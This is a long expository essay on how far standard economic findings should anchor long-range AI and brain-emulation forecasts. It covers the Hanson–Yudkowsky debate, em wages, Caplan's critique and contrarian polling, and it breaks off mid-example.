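# Whether conventional economic findings should anchor long-range technological forecasts

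## What the disagreement is about

Long-range technological forecasters try to predict what a technology will do to an economy or a society decades ahead, often before the technology exists. They have little direct evidence, so their answers depend heavily on what they assume before looking at the technology itself. Economics offers ready-made assumptions about trade, wages, prices and growth, and forecasters disagree over how far to rely on them. The argument took shape in the late 2000s between two bloggers, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and most of its examples since then have come from artificial intelligence.

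The disagreement affects, for example, forecasts of what people would earn if machines could do all human work. A forecaster who starts from accepted economics may recall that over two centuries of labour-saving machinery, workers found other jobs and their pay rose. This forecaster would then assume that wages will hold up unless someone gives a reason to expect otherwise.

A forecaster who keeps economic reasoning but sets aside the past record will notice that a machine worker is a manufactured good. Firms will build more of them for as long as the price exceeds the cost, the price will fall towards the cost, and no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work. The AI-safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, guesses that the machine would cost well under ten cents an hour to run, too little for a human competitor to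 live on. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for chips, software and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company.)

Another forecaster might follow Yudkowsky's (2009) proposal in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster* to find economists who have correctly disagreed with prevailing opinion on other subjects, and adjust the forecast towards what they expect.

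Each of these forecasters has an anchor, a default estimate to start from and to leave only for a stated reason. A conventional finding is a conclusion that most economists working on a question accept, whether it comes from theory or from an observed pattern. A contrarian claim is one that most relevant experts reject. *Is my view contrarian?* (Luke Muehlhauser, 2014) quotes a passage in which Hanson holds that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones. Yudkowsky agrees that the majority is right about most things, but he and Hanson differ over what to do about the exceptions.

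Conventional findings support forecasts of both high and low wages, so they do not settle the wage question by themselves. Byrnes derives high wages from the principle that people always find new productive work, and low wages from the principle that goods get cheaper as producers make more of them. He regards both principles as traditional. Hanson starts from standard findings, adds as few unusual assumptions as he can, and expects very low wages in a world of brain emulations, which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would.

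### Theory, regularity and condition

Economic theory here means reasoning from incentives, prices and constraints to an outcome. For example, if anyone can set up a factory (free entry) and machine workers sell for more than they cost to build, new firms will keep building them until the profit is gone. This argument doesn't rely on past data about machine workers, and it fails only if a premise is false, for instance if a patent keeps new firms out.

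A historical regularity is a pattern in past data that no theory guarantees will continue. For example, income per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year for more than a century, doubling about every 35 years. But for most of recorded history before the industrial revolution, incomes hardly grew at all.

Some conventional findings combine a theoretical result with a historical regularity. One example is the finding that additional workers move into new work that pays well. Economists can nearly derive from theory that people will find something useful to do however many workers arrive, since wants have no obvious limit and wages can adjust. But good pay for the new work is a historical regularity, so a forecaster who cites the finding to predict good wages is relying on the historical record, perhaps without noticing.

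Forecasters also differ in how much they commit to. A conditional forecast describes what follows if a stated assumption holds, and leaves open how likely the assumption is. An unconditional forecast describes what the forecaster expects to happen. Muehlhauser cites an unconditional forecast from a 2011 poll, in which 42% of the participants at a conference on quantum foundations expected a useful quantum computer in 10 to 25 years. Byrnes's forecast of a starvation wage is conditional. He assumes free markets, the rule of law and machines that do not seize control, and he calls those assumptions highly dubious. He mainly expects an AI takeover, after which the wage question hardly matters.

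In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) builds a conditional forecast almost entirely from theory. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can do any kind of work, including physical and social work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. A person who does a task frees the computing needed to do it, so in a competitive market the person earns at most what that computing would produce elsewhere. The wage stays above zero because computing always has another use. Output grows with the stock of computing, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, which puts ten billion brains at no more than 10²⁸, compared with 10⁵⁴ for all the computers an economy might eventually run.

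Workers as a group still do not lose in this model, though some individuals may. If total wages fell below their old level, a representative slice of the workforce could raise total output by withdrawing and producing as people did before AGI, which is impossible in an economy that already uses everything efficiently. The proof requires that computing and skill be the only scarce inputs. If people also need land or energy, and the machine economy competes for them, the result is no longer guaranteed. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, since AGI would also expand the supply of such inputs. This assumption about scarce inputs probably explains much of the difference between his result and Byrnes's hungry worker, since both men tie the human wage to the cost of the machine that could replace the worker.

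Even this forecast relies partly on a historical regularity. Restrepo defends the assumption that computing power will grow indefinitely by pointing to Moore's law, the long record of chips becoming denser and cheaper.

Forecasters who reason from the past must also choose a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as similar to the new one. If AGI is classed with looms, tractors and cash dispensers, the record favours workers. A commenter on Byrnes's *Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (2025) instead compares AGI to the arrival of the car, with human workers in the place of the horses, which is a much worse precedent. Forecasting from similar past cases, called the outside view, guards against being misled by a persuasive story about why this time is different. The inside view works from the details of the new case, as Restrepo does with tasks and computing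 costs. It can identify a difference that no past case shows, but it relies on an untested chain of reasoning.

### Whose agreement counts

Whether a finding is conventional or a claim is contrarian depends on what the experts think, and so on who counts as an expert. Muehlhauser, who at the time ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from AI, uses his own atheism as an example. By his figure, only about 2% of people are atheists. Believers probably dominate among scholars who specialise in arguments about God's existence, so atheism looks contrarian there too. But nearly all of those believers believed before they met the arguments, and unbelievers seldom choose the career. Atheism no longer looks contrarian if the experts are philosophers and physicists instead. The surveys he cites found that 72.8% of philosophers were atheists and 77.9% of physicists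 and astronomers were disbelievers.

His view that AGI would probably turn out extremely badly is harder to compare with expert opinion. A survey of the 100 most-cited AI authors suggested that they were less pessimistic, but he doubts that they were the right people to ask, since they knew current methods and had mostly not thought about long-run effects. He calls the people who do study long-run effects "scholastic experts", meaning that they know the arguments but have not shown that they predict better than anyone else. They also hold no standard credential and are self-selected, since a person who thought AGI remote would work on something else. One reader objected that the parallel with theologians fails, because nobody brings up children to believe in dangerous AI and people usually come to the view only after meeting the arguments. Another replied that children pick up the belief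 from films and science fiction.

Even a well-defined group can give inconsistent answers. Pollsters asked the quantum-computer question at two conferences in the same field, two years apart. The share choosing 10 to 25 years fell from 42% to 22%, and the share choosing 50 to 100 years rose from zero to 21%.

It is easier to say who counts as an economist than who counts as an AGI forecaster, but it is still hard to say what economists as a group think about machines that do all human work. A commenter on Byrnes's post says that most economists, like most academics, are sceptical that superintelligence will arrive within a decade or so. The same commenter describes a growing group of economists who take transformative AI seriously, meaning AI that would change the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. An economist commenting on *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*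 reports that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and editors avoid risk, so papers that slightly modify the established literature are easier to publish. If that is common, more economists depart from the standard assumptions than published papers suggest. Both accounts are the impressions of people who chose to comment, and neither shows how many economists hold each view.

In *Common sense as a prior*, the philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) proposes a general rule, which is to believe what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had one's own evidence and were trying to be accurate. The signs of trustworthiness must be ones that many people would accept, such as scientific achievement or success in a competitive field that rewards good prediction. Personal admiration is not enough, because people tend to admire those who share their blind spots. Beckstead suggests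 the top tenth of people with an Ivy League education or its equivalent as a rough working group. The forecaster finds out what these people think, lists the information and analysis he or she has to add, and considers what they would make of it.

Under this rule, the coalition also decides how much to trust specialists. Beckstead expects it to defer to physicists about physics but give economists only partial weight, so a finding that most economists accept would be a weaker default for him than for Hanson.

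The rule allows dissent if the coalition would change its mind after seeing the evidence, and Beckstead suggests testing this by trying to persuade its members. Beating them in argument proves little. He imagines a brilliant creationist who defeats an ordinary student in debate, and thinks the student's views should hardly change. He answers the objection that elites are often wrong by saying that forecasters must show they are wrong less often. He concedes that the rule is weakest where a bet against common opinion has little downside, could have a very large upside and resolves fairly soon, and where people will not weigh arguments carefully.

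He mentions only briefly a further difficulty with forecasts decades ahead. People try harder to be accurate when they are rewarded for it now, and almost nobody is rewarded now for an accurate forecast for 2060. Able people may therefore apply their common sense least carefully to this kind of question.

Muehlhauser adapts Beckstead's rule to decide which specialists count. He grants that it may be even harder to use than a poll of experts, because someone must still pick the trustworthy people, guess what they would think and weight the guesses. In practice he looks for an obvious and fairly trustworthy body of experts. If he finds none, he gives up on deciding whether his view is contrarian and stays very uncertain about it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, told him by email that he would rather watch for warning signs than define "contrarian". Karnofsky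 worries when people who have studied a subject longer, and who otherwise think as he does, say he is wrong, but he worries less if the critics belong to a dysfunctional field with a bad track record.

### The usual defaults

Four findings serve as defaults most often. The first is *gains from trade*, which means that two parties can both benefit from exchange even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. Restrepo adds that this does not reserve any task for the weaker party, since a large enough partner will do some of everything essential. The second is that there is *no fixed quantity of work* for new workers or machines to use up, because people find further things worth doing. The third is *diminishing returns*, which means that increasing one input while the others stay fixed adds less and less output. Many growth models include a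 similar effect in research, where ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances. The fourth is *steady growth at the frontier*, where the richest economies have grown by roughly 2% a year per person through electrification, the car and the computer.

### Chronology

- 2006–2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky become the primary authors of the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, according to the EA Forum. In 2008 they debate there whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to outgrow the rest of the economy.
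- 2009: Yudkowsky founds the forum LessWrong in March and publishes his proposal about contrarians in December.
- 2013–2014: Beckstead's post appears in August 2013 and Muehlhauser's in March 2014.
- 2016: Hanson publishes *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy of brain emulations.
- 2023: Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* sets out a debate, held that spring, on the economic effects of AI able to do most or all human tasks.
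- 2025: Byrnes argues in January that economists cannot consistently hold all their traditional principles about AGI, and in August that economic training misleads people about it. Restrepo's chapter follows in October.
- 2026: *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a paper from July, divides workers into three groups. Wages fall for those whom AI can replace, keep pace with GDP for those whose work is specific to final goods, and outpace GDP for those whose work complements AI.

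## The case for starting from standard findings

*The Age of Em* is Hanson's longest attempt to forecast a distant economy with ordinary academic tools. He assumes the arrival of brain emulation, which futurists have discussed for decades, and works out its consequences from basic results in economics, sociology, engineering and other fields. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he says that the scenario was already standard among futurists and that he applied "standard-consensus social science to it", a combination few people had tried.

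Hanson chose this method partly to guard against his own judgment. Someone who builds a detailed picture of the future without colleagues checking each part can make one idiosyncratic choice after another and end up with something useless. Hanson tells Fitch that he takes this danger seriously, so he tries to limit his contrariness to one big assumption, that emulations arrive, and to use only the most basic results of each field after that.

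He compares forecasting to economic history. Historians try to describe a whole place and time from scattered documents and objects, and fill the gaps with theory. A forecaster has fewer details, and so needs more theory.

The forecaster also has to simplify. Hanson describes the em economy after it has settled down, because an equilibrium is easier to analyse than a transition. He assumes that supply and demand operate with little regulation, and that people can copy, pause, erase, speed up and slow down ems but can hardly alter them otherwise. When nobody fully understands why a practice exists today, he assumes that it has some reason and will continue. People swear, for example, so he expects ems to swear too.

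In a May 2015 George Mason University funding proposal, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, Hanson says he applied as many simple standard tools as he could make relevant, because formal models are slow to build and cover little ground. The result is broad and mostly qualitative. He proposed using the same method on a different scenario, in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools, starting from existing models of what software costs to write, test and adapt.

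### Testing ideas where the answers are known

Hanson (2008) gave the general argument for this approach in *Test Near, Apply Far*, a post from his debate with Yudkowsky that is collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. He argues that theories and concepts are easy to invent, and that most of them turn out to be no help. People learn which ones work by trying them on "near" subjects, where they know a lot and can check the results. When people must say something about a "far" subject, where they know little, he advises them to rely on ideas that have already passed such tests.

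One of his examples is prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events. Companies often asked him whether such markets could forecast topics decades away. He said they could, but that anyone who doubted the markets should test them on other topics. A good test needs many similar questions that resolve soon, and rival forecasts to compare with the market's.

A reader of Overcoming Bias objected that Newton and Einstein did the reverse, since they could test their theories more easily on distant objects and then apply them close to home. This is more an objection to the word "near" than to the rule, because Hanson uses "near" to mean subjects that people know well, and astronomers knew the motions of the planets well.

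Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have anticipated the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that observers at the time might not have had enough evidence to predict it reasonably well. This limits his rule, because a forecaster may face something whose important features have no tested counterpart.

In a longer reply, *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky argued that past data often fit several theories with different implications for the future. His example was Moore's law, the doubling of computer chips' power about every eighteen months. This pattern fits steady progress per calendar year and steady progress per year of thinking by chip designers equally well. Nobody can separate the two readings using past data, because human designers have always thought at about the same speed.

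The readings come apart if the designers are emulations running on the chips they design. On the calendar reading, doublings still take eighteen months. On the thinking-time reading, the designers work twice as fast after one doubling, so the next takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and the whole infinite series fits into three years. In symbols, let *t* be calendar time and *y* the time the designers have experienced. If computer speed grows as e^y, and the designers' experience passes at that speed, then

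dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t),

where *C* is a constant. The value of *y* becomes infinite when *t* reaches *C*. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a realistic forecast. Physical limits would stop the growth, and any long pause in chip progress would slow it. His point was that two people could both claim the support of the same history and reach wildly different conclusions.

Hanson objected that this model left out items that even the simplest growth models usually include. He preferred ideas from fields where hundreds of researchers had worked full-time for decades, comparing theories with each other and with data. He also said that he had asked only for ideas that researchers had vetted, while Yudkowsky kept applying a higher standard by asking whether history had verified them.

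Yudkowsky then asked how many new assumptions a forecaster could add to a standard model before it stopped being standard. He complained that Hanson's paper on growth with machine workers ignored the possibility of minds that think faster than people. Hanson answered that economists' simplest models combine the number of workers, their hours, their speed and their training into a single quantity of labour. But having a hundred times as many researchers may achieve much less than giving the original researchers a hundred times as long, since each result builds on earlier ones. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in research.

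Hanson never gave a general test for how far a forecaster may modify a standard model, so forecasters could choose modifications for the conclusions they produce. But Yudkowsky's examples do not show that an untested model is better, and he conceded that futurism has no simple rule for picking the right abstraction. Where the standard model omits something that clearly matters, such as thinking speed, a forecaster can give a reason for departing from it. Elsewhere, Hanson's default of starting from standard findings seems safer.

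The default can also be a historical regularity. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says the "most reasonable default assumption" is that AI progress will resemble past progress in computer science and other technology. Most innovation consists of many small advances with an occasional larger one. He thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and that the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones.

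The size of the typical advance affects the chance of an early surprise. Suppose human-level AI will take 200 years on average. If it depends on one breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is about half a percent each year, which Hanson agrees is high enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on thousands of small advances and researchers are only halfway there, the chance that they finish in the next five years is far lower. Hanson gave this estimate in 2019, before chatbots built on large language models were widely used, and based it on his judgment that the field was not close to human-level AI. That judgment did not come from economic theory, so a reader could reject his timing and still accept his account of em wages.

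### Unusual questions, ordinary answers

Hanson's other argument for standard findings is about the people who hold them. In *Best Case Contrarians*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he says that over many topics the median estimate is the most accurate, and that accuracy falls towards the highest and lowest estimates. He states this as a general pattern and gives no figures. If it holds, anyone with an extreme estimate needs a particular reason to think they know more than the others.

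He thinks the best such reason is a conformity trap, in which each member of a group does something harmful because the others do it. Salmon swim up dangerous rivers because other salmon go there to mate. Investors may back cryptocurrency projects they think little of, because they need other investors to join them. Someone who sees the trap and has little invested in it may be right to try something else. Such attempts can be worth making even if most fail, as long as the successes are valuable enough.

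This defence helps a long-range forecaster less than it helps an entrepreneur. It justifies trying an alternative when the potential gain is large, but it doesn't make the contrarian's beliefs more accurate in general, as Hanson himself says.

In *Prefer Contrarian Questions* he advises people who enjoy disagreeing to disagree about which topics deserve study, but to accept standard views on how to answer them. Academics cluster around recently published topics and favour those that let them display difficult methods. Popular writers favour subjects that are easy to explain and that flatter their readers. So a topic may be neglected for reasons unrelated to its importance, but when experts reject an answer, that is evidence that it is wrong. He had earlier warned people, in a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes, not to take pleasure in disagreeing with the majority alongside their friends.

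Hanson presents his work on brain emulation as an example. His question was contrarian because almost nobody else studied its social effects, but he tried to answer it with ordinary assumptions and methods. He admits that he might be deceiving himself about why he chose the topic, though he takes comfort that such a mistake would do little damage to his conclusions.

One reader replied that a contrarian should aim to improve the group's opinion, not necessarily to be right. If a prediction market puts the chance of ems at 1% and a trader has good reason to think it is 10%, the trader should buy, even though ems remain unlikely. This is a sound argument for stating a minority view, but it doesn't help us decide whether the 10% is well founded, which is what worries Hanson.

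### Long chains and alternative routes

Arithmetic supports making few unusual assumptions. If a forecast needs five independent claims to be true, and each has a 30% chance, the chance that all five are true is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Replacing five bold claims with five reliable ones therefore makes it more than 240 times as likely that all five are true.

The calculation depends on the claims being independent. If the five 30% claims are either all true or all false, the chance that all are true is still 30%. The calculation also depends on accepted claims being as reliable as the forecaster thinks, which is a separate question from how many people accept them.

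A long list of reliable claims will still contain errors. If 66 independent claims are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is below one in a thousand. *The Age of Em* makes hundreds of specific forecasts, and Hanson puts the odds that all of them are correct below one in a thousand. He asks critics to judge his average accuracy instead, assuming that ems exist. The chance that anyone ever builds an em doesn't affect this measure of accuracy, though it matters to someone deciding how much to prepare for an em economy.

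In *Technology Forecasting*, Gwern objects to how critics use this kind of multiplication against new technologies. A critic lists the steps a technology seems to need, gives each a low probability, multiplies the probabilities and concludes that the technology will never work. But engineers can often replace or avoid a difficult step. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of producing the nuclear material for its bombs, and only one had to succeed. Critics of early aviation could truthfully have said that the Wright brothers would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but people learned to fly without doing so.

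Having alternative routes raises a project's chance of success. If a project has five independent routes and each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or 17%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. That chance would be lower if the routes shared an obstacle that could block them all.

Gwern accepts the multiplication in some cases. A law of physics may rule out every route, or a technology may depend on a step that engineers can perform in only one or two ways, all of them hard. His example of the second case is breeding human embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again. He expects writing a whole genome from scratch to succeed first, because chemists have many ways to join the pieces of DNA.

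To estimate whether engineers will reach some goal, a forecaster should add up the probabilities of the different routes to it, but to estimate whether a particular story about the consequences is true, the forecaster should multiply the probabilities of the claims it depends on. Human-level machines could come from emulations (ems), accumulated software or a new design, and a forecast that they will arrive needs only one of these. Hanson's forecast that ems will hold more conservative values than people do today depends on emulations in particular, and on his theory that wealth made modern people more liberal.

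Yudkowsky used the same distinction in 2008 to defend his forecast that a machine could improve itself very quickly. He gave several reasons to expect a sudden jump and said they did not all have to be true. Hanson replied with an analogy to business plans. An entrepreneur can construct many models in which sales explode, but few million-dollar investments ever return billions, so investors are right to be sceptical however many such models they see. How strongly a list of possible routes supports a forecast depends on the probability of each route, which Hanson would estimate from past cases.

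### Why em wages fall

Hanson's forecast of very low wages for ems, or brain emulations, shows how far a conventional method can lead from present experience. It starts by assuming that engineers can scan a brain in enough detail to record its cells and connections, then run a model of those cells on a computer. Hanson compares this to moving an old program to a new machine by imitating the old machine, which doesn't require understanding the program. The em can then do the original person's job.

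The economics follows in a few steps.

1. *Copying is nearly free.* Once a company has a scan of a good lawyer, it can make a second lawyer as easily as a second copy of a file. The main cost of using the copy is the computer hardware, energy, cooling and space that it needs. Call this cost *c* per hour.
2. *A high wage attracts copies.* Suppose that em lawyers earn $50 an hour and *c* is $1. Whoever runs another copy gains $49 for every hour it works. That may be a company that owns the copy, or an existing em who wants to make more of itself.
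3. *More copies lower the wage.* Employers give the first copies the most valuable work and pay less for each additional one. The wage falls as the number grows.
4. *The process stops at cost.* While the wage *w* is above *c*, someone profits from adding copies. If *w* falls below *c*, people switch copies off. The wage settles where *w* = *c*.
5. *More work does not raise the wage.* If demand for lawyers doubles, companies run more lawyers at the same cost. And if hardware gets cheaper, *c* falls and the wage falls with it.

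Ems also need computer time when they rest, so an em who works half of its waking hours must earn about 2*c* for each hour of work. This fits the book's description, quoted by Fitch, that most ems can barely afford to exist while working hard for half or more of their waking hours. Blue-collar and white-collar jobs pay the same because companies can fill either kind by copying ems.

The standard finding is that there is no fixed quantity of work, so the economy may find useful jobs for trillions of ems. It may still pay each of them only enough to keep running. In *Caplan Debate Status* Hanson says that wages are high today because employers have very few substitutes for human workers. The historical pattern of rising pay since the industrial revolution depended on this scarcity. Before then, he argues, almost all humans normally earned wages near subsistence.

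A reader of an exchange on Econlib (2016) doubted the comparison with earlier centuries. In Thomas Malthus's theory of population, wages fell because people had many children. Ems are not copied by accident, so the reader asked why anyone would make so many. In the derivation, the motive is profit. Each owner gains by adding a copy as long as the wage exceeds the cost, even if all the owners together would earn more by making fewer copies.

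The same reader asked why biological people, if they were in charge, would allow it. This is a better objection, because the result depends on competition. A government could limit copying or set a minimum wage, or a few companies could own all the good scans and agree to keep prices up. Hanson assumes neither will happen, and he chose light regulation partly because it simplifies the analysis.

Hardware could also become scarce. If ems compete for limited energy or land, the cost of running a copy, *c*, rises as their number grows, and the owners of energy and land collect the increase. The wage still equals *c*, but *c* may no longer be small.

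The wage result is less fragile than most of the book because it does not depend on the workers being emulations. Any machine that does a person's job has the same effect on wages if competing companies can produce it cheaply, as in Byrnes's forecast for AGI. Biological people competing with such machines could no longer earn enough to live on. Hanson expects them to live on investments instead, since for a while they could own most of the em economy.

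### Who would be emulated

The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, attacked the method in June 2016. Hanson had invited critics to imagine tenured social scientists forecasting the em economy with simple and widely accepted theories, and asked where he would rank among them for accuracy and number of forecasts. Caplan replied on Econlib (2016) that standard theories are "not enough to even get started". He argued that everything depends on which people companies choose to copy, and that no standard theory predicts that choice.

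Caplan thought that companies would copy the most docile and robot-like people and treat the copies as slaves. He expected most humans to regard ems as machines, so neither sympathy nor law would protect them. If so, at least 90% of Hanson's details were wrong. Caplan placed Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and at the 99th or higher for the number of forecasts.

One of Hanson's two answers was that most of his forecasts do not depend on how docile ems are. *My Questions For Bryan* lists several, including low wages caused by rapid copying, city sizes limited by traffic, and training a few ems and then copying them many times. He seems right about wages. Slave owners would still have to pay for their ems' hardware and energy, and competition between owners would push the price of em labour down to that cost. Slavery would change how ems lived and who received any surplus.

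Caplan agreed to check five random pages from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology. He selected 23 statements and judged Hanson "only 80% wrong". In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four as misreadings, a dispute over a word, or a point on which Caplan gave no verdict. He counted 12 disagreements among the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like, and without them the figure would be 31%. This was one critic's opinion of a few pages, scored by the book's author, so it is weak evidence of the book's accuracy. The audit does show that the question of who is emulated affects a large minority of the claims, far fewer than 90%.

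Hanson's other answer was that standard research offers evidence about who would be emulated. Both men agree that competition selects the most productive combination of people, training and working conditions. The best evidence is therefore today's most productive workers, who Hanson says are not robot-like. He had read dozens of productivity studies and found none in which docile or tortured workers were more productive in modern jobs. He also pointed out that early scans would probably destroy the original brain, so the first people scanned would either expect good treatment for their copies or die against their will.

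Caplan replied that those studies cover workers who are free to quit. He thinks fear can motivate even complex work when workers cannot leave, and he cites the scientists who built Stalin's atomic bomb. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson cites research on slavery suggesting that owners treated slaves in complex jobs less harshly, and would not have earned much more by being harsher. He also complains that Caplan has barely explained why ems would be robot-like. Caplan responds in *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, that docile slaves are more profitable because owners need not spend resources on frightening them.

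Caplan has found a gap in the method. The standard findings cover both free employees and slaves, and the forecaster must decide which group ems would resemble. Existing consensus cannot settle that choice, because it depends on laws and attitudes that do not exist yet. Hanson's evidence suggests that torture would be less profitable than Caplan supposes, but it cannot show that ems would be free.

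The two also disagreed about growth. Hanson forecasts that the em economy would double in size every month or so, using standard growth models in which factories can produce substitutes for workers. Caplan accused him of "mechanically applying standard growth theory" to a situation its designers never had in mind, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree, though nobody had polled them. Hanson answered that the same bottleneck argument would have ruled out earlier accelerations, such as the one from farming to industry.

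If Caplan's guess is right, Hanson has used conventional findings to reach a contrarian claim. His advice to defer to experts on answers then becomes ambiguous, because it could mean deferring to the theories they accept or to the forecast they would make themselves. Hanson defers to the theories, and he has a reason to, since growth economists have studied their models carefully and mostly have not thought about ems. But those economists also know where their models fail, and a forecaster who ignores their reaction loses that knowledge.

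### When fields contradict each other

In a later post, Hanson describes a way to be contrarian and still usually right. Consensus views in different fields often conflict, and the specialists may not know it. Someone who learns the main results of many fields can find these conflicts and work out which field is more likely to be correct. The conclusion will be contrarian in one field but rest on a standard finding from the other. He says this strategy contributed to both of his books and to his work on prediction markets, aliens and cultural drift.

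He argues that such opportunities last because specialists seldom accept correction from outside their field. They often know another field only through newspapers, and cannot believe that its experts hold a view that contradicts their own.

The strategy goes further than the method of *The Age of Em*, in which Hanson tried to avoid personal judgments by accepting what each field already believed. He must now judge between fields, and there is usually no body of experts on that question. He says the choice often isn't hard, but he doesn't report how often he has chosen correctly.

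Starting from standard findings also requires reading other fields accurately. During the argument with Caplan, Hanson reviewed the research on slavery and posted a summary of about 1,600 words. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016) replied that the review was too quick, that some of its statements were wrong, and that specialists could reasonably dispute others.

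## The case for pooling contrarian judgments

Hanson's strategy of setting one field against another requires the forecaster to decide which field is right. A forecaster who cannot judge the arguments might judge the people making them, by checking whether they were right about other disputed questions. Yudkowsky proposed a way to do this in *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*. He starts from a guess that people who hold one contrarian view are more likely than average to hold others, though he admits he has no experiment to support it. For example, someone who thinks explosives brought down the World Trade Center is probably also more likely to believe in homeopathy.

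Yudkowsky then argues that people come to contrarian views in different ways. His example is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Some believers learned enough physics and probability to follow the argument, and worked out which physicists to trust. Those habits should help them with other subjects. Other believers just like the thought that anything they can imagine is happening somewhere, and they may well believe in homeopathy too. He wants to identify the careful believers and see what else they think.

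He considers this worth the trouble because he thinks most people are wrong about some very important things. His examples are religion, diet and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them).

### The poll

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write a long list of contrarian claims, including some that the pollster is unsure about.
2. Ask ten thousand educated people what they think of each claim.
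3. Choose a few questions whose answers the pollster regards as certain. Yudkowsky picked atheism (true), many-worlds (true) and philosophical zombies (false). These zombies are imaginary beings that match humans physically but have no conscious experience.
4. Find the respondents who get those questions right.
5. Compare their opinions on the open questions with those of other contrarians.

Cold fusion is the claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature. If the people who pass the test were much more likely than other contrarians to believe in it, Yudkowsky says he would look into it more deeply, but he does not say he would believe in it himself.

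He also suggests a statistical method, singular value decomposition, that doesn't require the pollster to sort people by hand. The pollster makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each claim. The method finds a score *s* for each person and a weight *w* for each claim so that *s* × *w* is close to the person's answer. It then repeats this on the differences that remain between those products and the actual answers. If one set of scores is high for people who correctly answer the questions whose answers are certain, it may measure a general ability to be correct. But the strongest pattern in the table could easily be political, since politics links people's answers on many subjects.

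In a simpler version, the pollster wants to find out whether the economy will recover, and calls a thousand economists to ask whether they have a strong opinion on many-worlds. The pollster then compares the forecasts of those who say yes with the forecasts of those who say no and of economists in general. Yudkowsky had never heard of anyone conducting a survey like this.

The sample would probably be too small. If 50 of the thousand economists have a strong opinion on quantum mechanics and they split evenly, the pollster has two groups of 25 to compare. If individual estimates of the chance of recovery typically vary by 20 percentage points around the average, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 11 points before the pollster could rule out luck with much confidence.

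Yudkowsky treats the poll as a fallback. He prefers to examine the arguments, and says that indirect evidence about the people making them "should be spice, not meat".

### Choosing the test questions

The pollster's opinions determine who passes. If many-worlds is false, the poll will select people who share Yudkowsky's mistake. One reader, who had studied interpretations of quantum theory for years, said Yudkowsky had overlooked serious alternatives and that supporters of many-worlds still disagreed about what counts as a world. Another said anyone who cannot follow the mathematics should not be certain while physicists disagree.

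Yudkowsky replied that a test question needs only a true answer, which need not be obvious. Respondents can do the mathematics or pick the right physicists to trust. That answers the second reader's complaint, but the pollster still has to know that many-worlds is true. In *Contra Hallquist On Scientific Rationality*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends Yudkowsky against a critic but concedes that the objection about quantum mechanics is potentially the strongest of the four he answers.

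Yudkowsky points out another weakness himself. His three questions are rather abstract, and have more in common with each other than with a subject like nutrition. People who do well on them may just be good at philosophy. He considers adding others, such as whether Rorschach inkblot tests work (he says no), but a longer list is more likely to contain a mistake. With ten answers that are each 95% likely to be right, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is wrong, though one wrong answer out of ten would distort the results less than one out of three.

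A pollster can avoid this problem by using questions that evidence settles later. Alexander gave an example in 2015, when he took up Yudkowsky's idea and asked whether there is a "general factor of correctness", an ability that makes people right about unrelated controversies. Archaeologists once widely rejected the claim that people lived in the Americas before the Clovis culture, but later accepted it. A pollster could look for economists who believed the claim while it was unpopular, without having to decide who was right.

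Alexander would score people only on their departures from expert consensus, adding a point for each correct departure and subtracting one for each mistaken one. Someone who always agrees with the experts will be right most of the time, but a forecaster cannot learn from their record when to disagree. Alexander warns that a high score might only reflect intelligence or education, and that the poll might mainly identify people who are wrong about everything, which would not help anyone choose among the rest.

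He imagines a profession split evenly between two economic theories. In a 2005 survey, 66% of one camp and 33% of the other believe in pre-Clovis settlement, and in 2015 new finds prove the believers right. He asks whether someone who knows no economics should now favour the first camp, but does not answer. One archaeological question seems weak evidence, because the camp's members may have picked up the belief from the same colleagues. He then supposes that the first camp does better on nine questions out of ten. If each question were an independent coin toss, a given camp would do that well only about 1% of the time.

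Being right is also different from having good reasons. Aristotle suggested that there might be land around the South Pole, long before anyone had explored the region. In 1814, after many voyages had failed to find a great southern continent, the navigator Matthew Flinders wrote that there was "no probability" of another land mass nearly as large as Australia further south. Flinders had far better evidence than Aristotle, but he was wrong. A pollster who used this as a test question would score Aristotle above Flinders, so a poll needs many questions for such accidents to even out.

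### What one success is worth

Some invented figures show how much a forecaster can learn from a contrarian's success. Suppose that 10% of contrarians are reliable and that 60% of their contrarian claims are true, compared with only 5% for the other 90% of contrarians.

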